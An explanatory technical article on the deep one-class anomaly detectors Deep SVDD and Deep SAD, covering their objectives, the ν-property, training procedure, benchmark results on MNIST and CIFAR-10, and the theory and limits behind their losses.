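# Deep SVDD and Deep SAD: what deep one-class anomaly detectors assume and where they fail

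## What does it mean to learn what is normal?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding items that do not belong with the rest of the data, such as a fraudulent card payment or a cracked part on a production line. Deep SVDD (Deep Support Vector Data Description) and Deep SAD (Deep Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection) train a neural network for this task. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced Deep SVDD in *Deep One-Class Classification*, and Deep SAD followed in 2019–2020. Both build on the older idea of learning what ordinary data look like and treating data that differ as possible anomalies.

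In anomaly detection, "normal" means "of the kind the detector should accept". It does not refer to the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. An anomaly is any input that does not come from the process that produces the normal data.

### Why an ordinary classifier is not enough

A two-class classifier learns a boundary between two classes from examples of both. This works if the examples of each class resemble the data that will turn up later. Normal data are usually plentiful enough to meet that condition, but anomalies usually don't meet it because they are rare, unlabelled in most collections, and need not resemble one another. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of intact and scratched bottles can become very good at detecting scratches and still pass a bottle with no cap, because no bottle in its training data was missing one.

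Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that a set of labelled anomalies rarely represents an entire "anomaly class", because anything that is not normal is by definition an anomaly. If it does, they argue, the problem is classification and needs no special theory.

One-class classification instead learns a region that holds most normal data, using few or no examples of anything else. In open-set recognition, a system trained on several known classes must also reject inputs that belong to none of them. Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, describe one-class classification as the extreme case of this, with only one known class.

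A sufficiently large ball around the training data avoids false alarms, but it also admits nearly every anomaly. The region has to be tight, and without anomalies to test against, there is no direct way to measure how many it would admit. One-class methods use the region's volume as a substitute. The review by Ruff and colleagues explains that this is justified if anomalies are spread uniformly over a bounded space of possible inputs. The chance that an anomaly falls inside the accepted region is then the region's volume divided by the volume of the space, so a smaller region means fewer misses. If real anomalies instead cluster close to the normal data, a small volume is a much less reliable sign that few will be missed.

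### The smallest region that holds the data

The formal target is the minimum-volume set. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define it as follows. Let P be the distribution that produces the data and q the share of the data the region should hold. Among all regions G, choose the one that solves

minimise volume(G) subject to P(G) ≥ q.

For a standard Gaussian on a line and q = 95%, the minimum-volume set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. The half-line from −1.645 upwards also holds 95% of the probability, so it would reject normal inputs equally often, but its length is infinite. A minimum-volume set doesn't have to be round or even connected. In several dimensions, the minimum-volume sets of a Gaussian are ellipsoids, and for two Gaussians far apart the set has two pieces.

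The same object can also be described as a density level set, which contains every point where the probability density p(x) exceeds some level. The density is high where data are plentiful. Every density level set is a minimum-volume set, as Scott and Nowak note, and the converse holds unless the density has a flat stretch at exactly that level. Learning what is normal therefore means learning where the normal data are dense.

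A user wants to know whether an input came from a different process, but density only measures how common similar inputs are. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with a detector whose normal class is cats. A dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an unlikely member of the normal class. A density level set can exclude both. The detector will also miss an anomaly that lies where normal data are dense, however well the level set is estimated.

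One-class methods try to learn the boundary directly instead of estimating the entire density and then cutting it at the desired level. Estimating the density is a harder problem, because the density determines every level set and the detector needs only one. For classical nonparametric estimators, the sample needed for a given accuracy also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

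Most detectors give each input an anomaly score, with higher values meaning more anomalous, and flag the input if its score is above a threshold. At a given threshold, recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can increase either share but never reduce it.

Researchers often use the AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three anomalies score 4, 5 and 9. The anomalies at 4 and 5 each score higher than three of the normal inputs, and the one at 9 scores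 higher than all four. Ten of the twelve possible pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is about 83%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

With a threshold of 3.5, this detector catches all three anomalies and wrongly flags one normal input in four. With a threshold of 7, it raises no false alarms but catches one of the three anomalies. The AUC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it.

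The AUC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are, which matters a good deal in practice. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate finds nine of them and raises about 100 false alarms.

### The smallest sphere

Deep SVDD takes its name and its geometry from Support Vector Data Description, or SVDD, which Tax and Duin (2004) present in the paper *Support Vector Data Description*. The method looks for the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training data. With training points x₁, …, xₙ, centre c and radius R, it solves

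minimise R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The ξᵢ are slack variables, which allow training points to lie outside the sphere. Each point outside adds a penalty proportional to how far its squared distance from the centre exceeds R², while points inside have zero slack and add no penalty. Without slack, the sphere would have to contain every training point, and a single stray measurement could make it much larger.

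The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the objective penalises points outside the sphere. If the centre stays fixed and R² grows by a tiny amount δ, the first term of the objective rises by δ and the penalty falls by δ/(νn) for each point outside. Enlarging the sphere therefore lowers the objective whenever more than νn points are outside, so at the optimum at most νn are. A similar argument for shrinking the sphere shows that at least νn points lie on the surface or outside it. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 end up outside. If the training data are clean, ν roughly sets the false positive rate, although the bound applies only to the training points.

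A sphere in the space of raw inputs is a crude description of almost any dataset, but kernels let SVDD fit the sphere in a different space. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how alike two inputs are. For useful kernels, k(x, x′) equals the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′), where φ is a fixed map into another space, often one with infinitely many dimensions. SVDD can be rewritten so that the data enter only through dot products. Replacing each dot product with k then fits a sphere around the mapped points φ(xᵢ) without computing φ.

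The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ decides how quickly. The centre of the fitted sphere is a weighted average of mapped training points, with non-negative weights αᵢ that sum to one, so the squared distance of a new input from the centre works out as

‖φ(x) − c‖² = constant − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

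An input scores low if it resembles the training points with nonzero weight, and high otherwise. The boundary is round in feature space, but in input space it can bend around a crescent or split into separate regions. Ruff and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy dataset of two crescents of different sizes. An ellipsoid fitted to the raw coordinates must include the empty space between and around the crescents, while kernel SVDD can follow a non-convex outline.

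### A plane, and why it gives the same answer

The one-class support vector machine, or one-class SVM, is a close relative of SVDD. Schölkopf and colleagues (2001) proposed it in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. It uses a plane in place of a sphere. In the mapped space, it looks for the plane that has most of the data on one side, the origin on the other, and the greatest possible distance from the origin:

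minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here w is a vector perpendicular to the plane, ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product, and the plane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. The origin takes the place of the missing second class, and slack and ν have the same roles as before.

That looks arbitrary, and for some kernels it is. With the Gaussian kernel it makes geometric sense. Every input has similarity 1 to itself, so every mapped point lies at distance 1 from the origin, on the surface of a unit sphere. A plane slices a cap off that surface. So does a ball centred on the data, because for points on the unit sphere

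‖φ(x) − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2⟨c, φ(x)⟩,

and being close to c is the same thing as lying far out in the direction of c. The two methods therefore coincide. Perera and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the algebra, and for any kernel that depends only on the difference between its two inputs: one term of the SVDD problem becomes a constant, and what remains is the one-class SVM problem.

### What the theory guarantees

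With a Gaussian kernel, these methods find the right region in the limit. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, proved that the one-class SVM is a consistent estimator of density level sets. As the number of samples grows without bound and the bandwidth σ shrinks at a suitable rate, the function it learns converges to the true density, rescaled and cut off above a certain height. For level sets below that height, the estimated region in the limit balances probability against volume as well as the true region does.

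Convergence can be very slow. In the most favourable smoothness case that Vert and Vert treat, their bound on the error in ten dimensions shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/17, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the bound would take about 131,000 times as much data. The error on real data may fall faster than this upper bound does, but even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions rather than ten.

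The guarantee also depends on the kernel being fixed. The bandwidth changes with the sample size, but the form of the map φ is set before training, and the Gaussian kernel never maps two different inputs to the same point. The sphere can therefore be made small only by placing it well. Deep SVDD keeps the sphere but trains a neural network as the map, so it can also shrink the sphere by changing the map. The network can bring normal data together, but it may bring other inputs with them, because the kernel proof doesn't constrain what a trained map does away from the training data. A small region in the network's output space need not correspond to a small region of inputs, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to Deep SVDD.

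### Why anyone wanted a deep version

Kernel methods still had practical drawbacks, including poor scaling to large datasets. Standard training uses a table of similarities between all pairs of training points, so without approximations, time and memory grow at least quadratically with the number of samples. For 60,000 images, the table has 3.6 billion entries. The trained detector also has to store its support vectors, which are the training points with nonzero weight, and compare each new input with them.

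The other drawback was that a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels compares images pixel by pixel, which is often the wrong measure of similarity. A white cat can be closer in pixel values to a white dog than to a black cat. Ruff and colleagues observed, when they proposed Deep SVDD, that kernel methods typically needed hand-engineered features to work on such data. Neural networks had become very good at learning features for other tasks, so it was natural to let a network learn them here, with the enclosing sphere as its training objective.

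Perera and colleagues name two desirable properties for such features. Compactness means that different images of the same class get similar representations, and descriptiveness means that images of different classes get distinct ones. An objective that pulls normal data towards a single point directly optimizes for compactness. It has no term for descriptiveness, which can't be measured from training data that contain only one class.

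## How does Deep SVDD train a network to enclose normal data?

Deep SVDD uses a neural network with weights W to map each input x to a vector φ(x; W) in a latent space. Training adjusts W to bring the vectors of normal data close to a fixed point c, the centre. Deep SVDD then treats an input whose vector lies far from c as a likely anomaly.

Ruff and colleagues proposed two training objectives. The soft-boundary objective follows SVDD closely and has an explicit radius. The one-class objective, which Deep SAD builds on, has no radius.

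### The soft-boundary objective

For training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a network whose layers have weight matrices W¹, …, Wᴸ, soft-boundary Deep SVDD solves

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max{0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²} + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

over the radius R and the weights W.

The first two terms are the SVDD objective, with each point's slack written as a maximum and the network's output in place of the kernel map. The last term, which SVDD does not have, is weight decay. Here ‖Wˡ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a weight matrix, so the term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Ruff and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁶, which makes the penalty very mild.

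The review by Ruff and colleagues derives the R² term from a bound on the cost of missed anomalies. Normal training data are enough to estimate the cost of false alarms, which is the average penalty for points outside the sphere. For the cost of misses, the review relies on its assumption that anomalies are spread uniformly over a bounded space. If an anomaly inside the sphere, at squared distance d from the center, costs R² − d, then the expected cost is at most R² times the share of the space that the sphere fills, and therefore at most R². Adding ν times this bound to the false-alarm cost and dividing the sum by ν gives the SVDD objective.

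The review derives this result for a sphere in the raw input space. Deep SVDD places the sphere in the latent space, so the same argument holds only if anomalies are uniformly distributed there, which training does not enforce.

### What ν controls

The SVDD argument about ν also applies to soft-boundary Deep SVDD, because it requires only a fixed centre and an optimal radius. At the optimum, at most a fraction ν of the training points lie outside the sphere, and at least a fraction ν lie on its surface or outside it. Ruff and colleagues call this the ν-property.

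To prove it, hold the weights still and write dᵢ for the squared distance of the i-th training point from c. The part of the objective that depends on the radius is

J(R²) = R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max{0, dᵢ − R²}.

As with SVDD, enlarging the sphere lowers J whenever more than νn points are outside, so at the optimum at most νn are.

The other bound follows from lowering R² by a tiny amount δ. The R² term falls by δ, and each point on the surface or outside adds δ/(νn) to J. If there were fewer than νn such points, J would fall, so at the optimum there must be at least νn of them. R² cannot be lowered if it is already 0, but then every point is on the surface or outside, so the bound still holds.

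If five training points have squared distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the center and ν = 0.3, then νn = 1.5. At R² = 3, two points are outside and J = 3 + (1 + 7)/1.5 ≈ 8.33. At R² = 4, only the point at 10 is outside and J = 4 + 6/1.5 = 8. At R² = 10, no point is outside and J = 10. The minimum is at R² = 4, where one of the five points is outside (0.2, at most ν) and two are on the surface or outside (0.4, at least ν).

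The minimum value of 8 is the mean squared distance of the outermost 30% of the points, which here means the whole point at 10 and half of the point at 4: (10 + 2)/1.5 = 8. In general, once R has its best value, the soft-boundary objective is the mean squared distance of the outermost ν share of the training data, plus weight decay.

If the stray point were at 1,000 instead of 10, the best R² would still be 4, but the penalty would rise from 4 to 664. For given weights, how far out a stray point lies therefore doesn't affect the radius. It does have a large effect on the weights, because soft-boundary training adjusts them to reduce the penalty for points outside the boundary.

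As in SVDD, the bounds apply only to the training points. Deep SVDD also trains the network's weights to bring those points close to c, so new normal data may well land farther out. The share of new normal data outside the sphere can be much higher than ν, even if the training data are clean.

The property also doesn't show that the detector works. A network that maps every input to c satisfies both bounds, because R = 0 and every point lies on the sphere's surface, with none outside.

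### The one-class objective

If nearly all the training data are normal, there is less reason to single out a share ν of them. Ruff and colleagues proposed a simpler objective for this case:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

over the weights W alone. This is the mean squared distance from the centre plus weight decay. For the five points above, the mean squared distance is 20/5 = 4, and half of the total comes from the single point at 10.

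When ν = 1, the "outermost share" is the entire training set, and the soft-boundary objective with its best R becomes the one-class objective. Lowering ν concentrates training on fewer and more distant points. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) describes the one-class form as requiring every sample to be close to the center, whereas classical SVDD tolerates outliers outside the sphere. The soft-boundary form also allows points outside the sphere, but gives each one weight 1/(νn) instead of 1/n. With ν = 0.1, such a point's gradient is ten times as large as it would be in the one-class form.

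The one-class loss, the mean squared distance from the network's outputs to c, equals the outputs' total variance when c is their mean. This holds at the start of training if c is the average over the same data. Later, the loss equals the variance plus the squared distance between c and the current mean output. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), which introduced Deep SAD, uses this link to variance to interpret training as lowering entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in all d directions, the entropy is (d/2)(1 + log(2πσ²)), so a smaller variance means a lower entropy.

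Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, relate the loss to probability density. Suppose that the network is invertible and that its outputs follow a Gaussian centred on c with variance ½ in each direction. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of an input x is then

‖φ(x; W) − c‖² − log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ at x. The determinant measures how much the network stretches or shrinks volume around x. Fitting the density by maximum likelihood would minimise the average of this whole expression. The one-class objective keeps the squared distance, drops the volume term and has weight decay in its place.

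The missing term matters because a network can bring a point close to c by shrinking the space around it. Maximum likelihood penalizes this shrinking, but the one-class objective does not, so a low score need not mean a high density. An ordinary Deep SVDD network is also not invertible, because its output has far fewer dimensions than its input. Abu Zaid and colleagues restore the volume term by using invertible networks in which the determinant is the same for every x.

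### Training, from start to finish

Training begins with an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an input into a short vector and a decoder reconstructs the input from that vector. Training minimises the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. In the 2018 experiments, the encoder had the same architecture as the Deep SVDD network, and the decoder mirrored it. The encoder reduced each small colour photograph from 3,072 numbers to 128. Ruff and colleagues trained the autoencoder for 350 epochs, or passes through the training data.

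After autoencoder pre-training, the network's output carries information about the input, because the decoder could not rebuild the image without it. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* describes the two stages as first keeping as much information about the input as possible and then making the representation compact. But pre-training only sets the starting weights, and nothing in the sphere objective stops the network from losing that information later.

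Deep SVDD then copies the encoder's weights into its own network and discards the decoder. It passes a sample of training data through the network once and uses the mean of the resulting vectors as the centre c, which stays fixed during training. If training could also adjust c, it could set all weights to zero and move c to the network's constant output. Every input, normal or anomalous, would then lie at distance zero from c, and the detector could not tell them apart. Deep SVDD also removes the bias terms, the constants that a network layer usually adds to its output, to guard against another way of reaching the same failure.

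Ruff and colleagues tried other positions for c and obtained similar results, but placing it near the initial outputs made training converge faster and more reliably. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026) used Deep SVDD to look for rare malignant cells on microscope slides. It followed almost the same procedure, with autoencoder pre-training and a fixed mean as the centre. It also made a small correction found in many implementations, which pushes any coordinate of c that is close to zero out to a small minimum size.

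Once c is fixed, the network is trained to minimize the sphere objective by gradient descent. Each step takes a random batch of training images, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the one-class form, the gradient of the squared distance with respect to an output vector is 2(φ(x; W) − c), so the vector is pulled toward c with a strength proportional to its distance. Because all inputs share the same weights, a step that brings one image's output closer to c also moves the outputs of other images, including those that never appeared in training.

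Ruff and colleagues trained on batches of 200 images with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They ran 150 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, then 100 epochs at 10⁻⁵.

The soft-boundary form also has to find R. The radius and the weights can differ greatly in size, so a single learning rate suits them badly. Ruff and colleagues therefore trained the weights for five epochs with R fixed, computed the best R for the current weights, and repeated. As the five-point example shows, they could find the best R by sorting the distances and cutting off the outermost ν share. Yi's *Tensorflow Implementation of Deep SVDD* does this one batch at a time. After ten warm-up epochs, it sets R to the (1 − ν) quantile of the distances in the current batch, for example the 90th percentile when ν = 0.1. A batch of 128 points gives only an estimate of the best radius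 for the whole training set.

In *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that using an average for c and a quantile for R is a heuristic that doesn't solve the full optimisation problem, and that this makes the detector less accurate. The objection is weak for R, because a quantile over all the training data is the exact optimum when the weights and c are held fixed. It is stronger for c, because once the weights have changed, there is no particular reason for the average of the initial outputs to be the best centre. But training can move the network's outputs towards c, which is impossible with a fixed kernel map, and this may be why Ruff and colleagues found that the exact position of c mattered little. Yang and colleagues instead learn c and R together with the weights, but their method needs some labelled anomalies.

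Software called Deep SVDD does not always follow the 2018 procedure. Bodziony's version for PyOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors, starts training from random weights, with no separate pre-training stage. It computes the centre c with one randomly initialised network and then trains a second one, so c need not lie near the second network's initial outputs. Poor results from such a version are therefore weak evidence against the original method.

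### Scoring a new input

After training, the anomaly score of a new input x is

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W*) − c‖²,

where W* denotes the trained weights. In the soft-boundary form, subtracting the final R² makes the score positive outside the sphere and negative inside. Some authors use the distance without squaring it, which leaves the order of the scores and the AUC unchanged.

Scoring an input takes one pass through the network. The detector stores only the weights, the centre and possibly the radius, whereas kernel SVDD has to store training data. This made Deep SVDD more practical for large datasets.

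The one-class form has no radius, so the user must set a threshold separately. Bodziony's version in PyOD takes an assumed share of anomalies in the training data, 10% by default, and places the threshold so that this share of the training scores lies above it. The default therefore flags one training point in ten even if the training data contain no anomalies. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* instead sets the threshold on a secondary dataset to reach a chosen false alarm rate. This is safer if the network has not trained on that dataset, because the network's scores on its training data tend to be too low.

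### The first results

Ruff and colleagues tested the method on two standard image collections, MNIST, which contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each collection supplied ten tasks. In each task, the network trained only on images of the one class treated as normal, about 6,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The test set held 10,000 images from all ten classes, and the other nine classes counted as anomalies. They also ran a smaller experiment on deliberately altered stop signs.

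The networks were small convolutional networks based on LeNet, a design from the 1990s. Convolutional layers slide small filters across an image and respond to local patterns such as edges. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 8 and 4 filters, and output 32 numbers. The CIFAR-10 network had three, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and output 128 numbers. The code for these experiments, *deep svdd* by Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, repeats each task with ten random seeds, for a total of a hundred training runs per dataset for each form of the method.

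The competitors included kernel SVDD and kernel density estimation, which builds a density by placing a small bump on every training point. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that a few splits are enough to isolate. The autoencoder used its reconstruction error as the score. AnoGAN, which relies on a network trained to generate normal images, scored an input by how closely the generator could reproduce it. Averaging the published results over the ten tasks gives these AUCs:

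| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 93.5% | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.5% |
| Kernel SVDD | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| AnoGAN | 91.3% | 61.8% |
| Autoencoder | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| Kernel density estimation | 86.9% | 64.9% |

On MNIST, one-class Deep SVDD did better than kernel SVDD on eight digits, tied on the digit 4 and did slightly worse on 0. The largest gain was on the digit 5, from 77.1% to 88.5%. The comparison slightly favoured kernel SVDD, because Ruff and colleagues chose its bandwidth using a tenth of the test data, including the labels, and reported the better of two values of ν.

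Deep SVDD started from the autoencoder's encoder. Training that encoder further towards c, and using distance from c as the score, added about five points over the autoencoder on both collections. The experiment changed the training and the score together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. With birds as the normal class, one-class Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, barely above chance. Its average equals that of kernel SVDD, but it did better on seven classes, by 15.2 points in total, and worse on deer, frogs and trucks, by 14.9 points in total. Some of the gains are too small to mean anything. For aeroplanes, the gain was 0.1 points, while the standard deviation across seeds was 4.1.

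Ruff and colleagues looked at the images that the density estimator ranked as most normal in the three classes where the shallow methods performed best, and found strong global structure. Most truck pictures divide horizontally into street and sky, and pictures of deer or frogs tend to share an overall colour. A kernel on raw pixels can detect these regularities directly, whereas a small convolutional network works with local patterns. They concluded that local features may be the wrong choice for these classes and that the architecture matters a great deal.

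This explanation is plausible, but it is based on inspecting examples, not on an experiment that changed the architecture. If it is correct, the shallow methods were partly recognising typical backgrounds. That gives a good AUC on this benchmark, but the methods would flag a truck photographed indoors as anomalous and might class a car on a street under an open sky as normal.

The one-class form also did slightly better than the soft-boundary form on both collections. Ruff and colleagues suggest that this is because the training sets contained no anomalies, so there was nothing to gain from leaving points outside. Soft-boundary training may also have played a part, because at the ν values they tried, 0.01 and 0.1, only about 2 or 20 images in a batch of 200 lie outside the sphere just after an update of R. Apart from weight decay, the other images have no influence on the weights until R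 shrinks again. In their review, Ruff and colleagues note that the one-class form converges faster.

Later work suggests that Deep SVDD's results on CIFAR-10 were limited more by its features than by the idea of pulling data towards a centre. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) started from a network already trained on other images and outperformed earlier one-class methods by large margins. As *How Low Can You Go?* (2023) explains, PANDA minimises the same squared distances to a fixed mean, but it uses a 152-layer network and scores an input by its distance to the nearest training examples instead of to c. By July 2026, an SVDD-type method that also trains on some anomalies had reached AUCs between 97.7% and 98.4% on the one-against-nine CIFAR-10 tasks (*Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection*, 2026).

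## How does Deep SAD use a few labelled anomalies?

Deep SVDD cannot learn from known anomalies, though a few are often available. A doctor may have reviewed a small part of a large collection of scans, or a factory may have kept some of its faulty parts. Deep SAD adds these labelled examples to the training loss. It leaves the network, the fixed centre and the anomaly score of one-class Deep SVDD unchanged.

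Semi-supervised classifiers could also train on this mixture, but they typically assume that similar inputs belong to the same class. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* points out that this assumption suits normal data but not anomalies, which need not resemble one another. Deep SAD therefore pulls normal data towards c and requires only that known anomalies lie away from it.

### The objective

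Suppose there are n unlabelled inputs x₁, …, xₙ and m labelled inputs u₁, …, uₘ. The label yⱼ is +1 if uⱼ is known to be normal and −1 if it is a known anomaly. Writing d(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖² for the squared distance from the centre, Deep SAD solves

minimise (1/(n+m)) Σᵢ d(xᵢ) + (η/(n+m)) Σⱼ d(uⱼ)^yⱼ + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

over the weights W. Unlabelled inputs contribute their squared distance, as in Deep SVDD, on the assumption that most of them are normal. Known normal inputs also contribute their squared distance, because the exponent is +1. For known anomalies the exponent is −1, so each contributes 1/d(uⱼ), which is large near the centre and small far from it. Without any labelled inputs (m = 0), the sum over j disappears and the objective is that of one-class Deep SVDD.

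The parameter η (eta) sets the weight of a labelled example relative to an unlabelled one. At η = 1, the value used in most of the experiments, labelling an input as normal does not change its contribution to the objective, though the label can help to place the centre. The experiments with image collections used only anomalies as labelled examples.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *ESAD*, write the objective differently, dividing the labelled sum by m and the unlabelled sum by n. If 1% of the training data are labelled, this gives each labelled example 99 times the weight of an unlabelled one at η = 1, so a value of η does not carry over from one version to the other.

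Training begins with the same autoencoder stage as Deep SVDD. The centre c is the mean output over the training data, excluding the labelled anomalies. Gradient descent then runs on batches of 200 examples, for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 100 epochs at 10⁻⁵. If 1% of the training data are labelled anomalies, a random batch contains two on average, and about 13% of batches contain none. Adding about 10⁻⁶ to the denominator of the inverse prevents division by zero.

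Deep SAD uses the labels only during training. Because of this, *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) can attach p-values to the inputs that Deep SAD flags with the same procedure it uses for Deep SVDD, by swapping in the Deep SAD network.

### Why the inverse distance

Subtracting the anomalies' squared distances from the loss is the simplest way to push them away, but it leaves the loss with no lower limit. Once the anomalies' total squared distance exceeds that of the normal data, the loss is negative, and doubling every distance from c makes it four times as negative. The network can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing these distances, and training did diverge in the experiments.

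A loss that levels off at some distance avoids this. For example, a hinge loss such as max{0, M − d} pushes an anomaly outwards until its squared distance d reaches a margin M. In the experiments, hinge losses were hard to optimise and less accurate. Robust losses such as the Hampel loss also level off, but they have one or more scale parameters, which are difficult to choose while the network is still changing all the distances. The margin M in a hinge loss is difficult to choose for the same reason.

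The loss for a labelled anomaly is 1/d, where d is its squared distance from the centre. This loss is smooth, never negative and has no margin to set. Its slope with respect to d is −1/d², while the slope for a normal input is +1 at every distance. The outward push on a labelled anomaly is therefore a hundred times as strong as the inward pull on a normal input at d = 0.1, equally strong at d = 1, and a hundredth as strong at d = 10.

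The push on a labelled anomaly fades quickly beyond a squared distance of about 1. This gives the latent space an absolute length scale, which Deep SVDD does not have. Halving every distance from c divides the Deep SVDD loss by four, whatever the distances were, but in Deep SAD it also makes the loss of each labelled anomaly four times as large. If pre-training leaves the labelled anomalies at a squared distance of 10 or more, they have little influence on the weights until training draws them closer.

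The scale also depends on how many normal inputs offset each anomaly in the loss. Suppose the network gives the same output to one labelled anomaly and 99 unlabelled inputs. Their combined loss at η = 1 is 99d + 1/d, which is smallest at d ≈ 0.1. At that point, the anomaly's term has a slope of about −100, which balances the total slope of 99 from the unlabelled inputs. The anomaly therefore ends up close to the centre despite its label.

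Changing η mostly changes this scale, because the push and pull on single examples balance at d = √η. Let A be the total squared distance of the normal data and B the total of the inverse squared distances of the labelled anomalies. If the network multiplies all squared distances by a factor t, the loss, apart from weight decay and the constant 1/(n+m), becomes

tA + ηB/t,

and its smallest value over t is 2√(ηAB). Here η only multiplies the result, so it has no effect on which arrangement of the points is best. A network without bias terms cannot stretch its outputs around c in exactly this way, but the calculation may help to explain why Deep SAD's AUC changed little when η ranged from 0.01 to 100.

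A squared distance of 1 is not a natural threshold for raising an alarm, because normal inputs may all lie far inside it, or some may lie outside. *A Novel Center-based Deep Contrastive Metric Learning Method* (2022), which proposes another loss based on distance from a centre, notes that the Deep SAD loss does not define a decision threshold.

Losses other than the inverse also work. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) proposed one called hypersphere classification in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*. It treats exp(−d) as the probability that an input is normal and applies cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The loss for a normal input is then −log exp(−d) = d, as before, and the loss for an anomaly is −log(1 − exp(−d)). The slope for an anomaly is about −9.5 at d = 0.1 and −0.16 at d = 2, so the push is much gentler than the inverse's near the centre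 and fades even faster far away. It equals the pull on a normal input at d = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Ruff and colleagues got the best results after also replacing the squared distance with a function that grows more slowly for distant points. With a large and varied set of outlier images, their version reached an average AUC of 95.9% on CIFAR-10, against 94.5% for Deep SAD.

### The entropy interpretation

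*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* interprets the method through information theory. Let X be a random input and Z its output vector, with Z⁺ standing for the output of normal data and Z⁻ for the output of anomalies. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the output reveals about the input, and H is the entropy. On this reading, Deep SAD aims to

maximise I(X;Z) + β (H(Z⁻) − H(Z⁺)),

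where β > 0 weighs the two goals. The outputs should keep information about the inputs while being concentrated for normal data and spread out for anomalies. High entropy for anomalies matches the idea that they come from many unrelated sources.

The link between distance and entropy rests on a bound. In one dimension, any distribution with variance σ² satisfies

H(Z) ≤ ½ log(2πeσ²),

with equality only for a Gaussian. This supports the argument for normal data, because a small variance forces the entropy to be low. For anomalies the argument needs a large variance to force the entropy to be high, and an upper bound cannot show that. The paper assumes that the outputs are Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction, in which case variance does determine entropy. Nothing in training makes them Gaussian.

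Suppose that half the anomalies have outputs spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01 around −10, and the other half over an equally narrow interval around +10. The variance is about 100. A Gaussian with that variance has an entropy of 3.7, but the two clusters have an entropy of log 0.02 ≈ −3.9, below even the 1.4 of a standard Gaussian. The inverse loss does not require the anomalies to vary at all. If the network sends every known anomaly to one point at a squared distance of 100 from c, each adds only 0.01 to the loss. Such a detector would still give these anomalies high scores, so this gap in the theory need not harm detection. But it means that Deep SAD permits anomalies to be spread out without encouraging it.

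Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, object that many steps in the information-theoretic explanation, including the inverse distance, "are not rigorously justified". They derive two alternatives from variational autoencoders, which learn an approximate probability model of the data. One raises the likelihood of normal data and lowers that of known anomalies. The other assigns the two groups to different regions of the latent space.

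With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data labelled, their better method reached 74.5% by averaging five networks, against 72.6% for Deep SAD. A single network scored 72.3%. The two methods are derived quite differently but reach nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from separating known anomalies from normal data, and that exactly how the two are pushed apart matters less.

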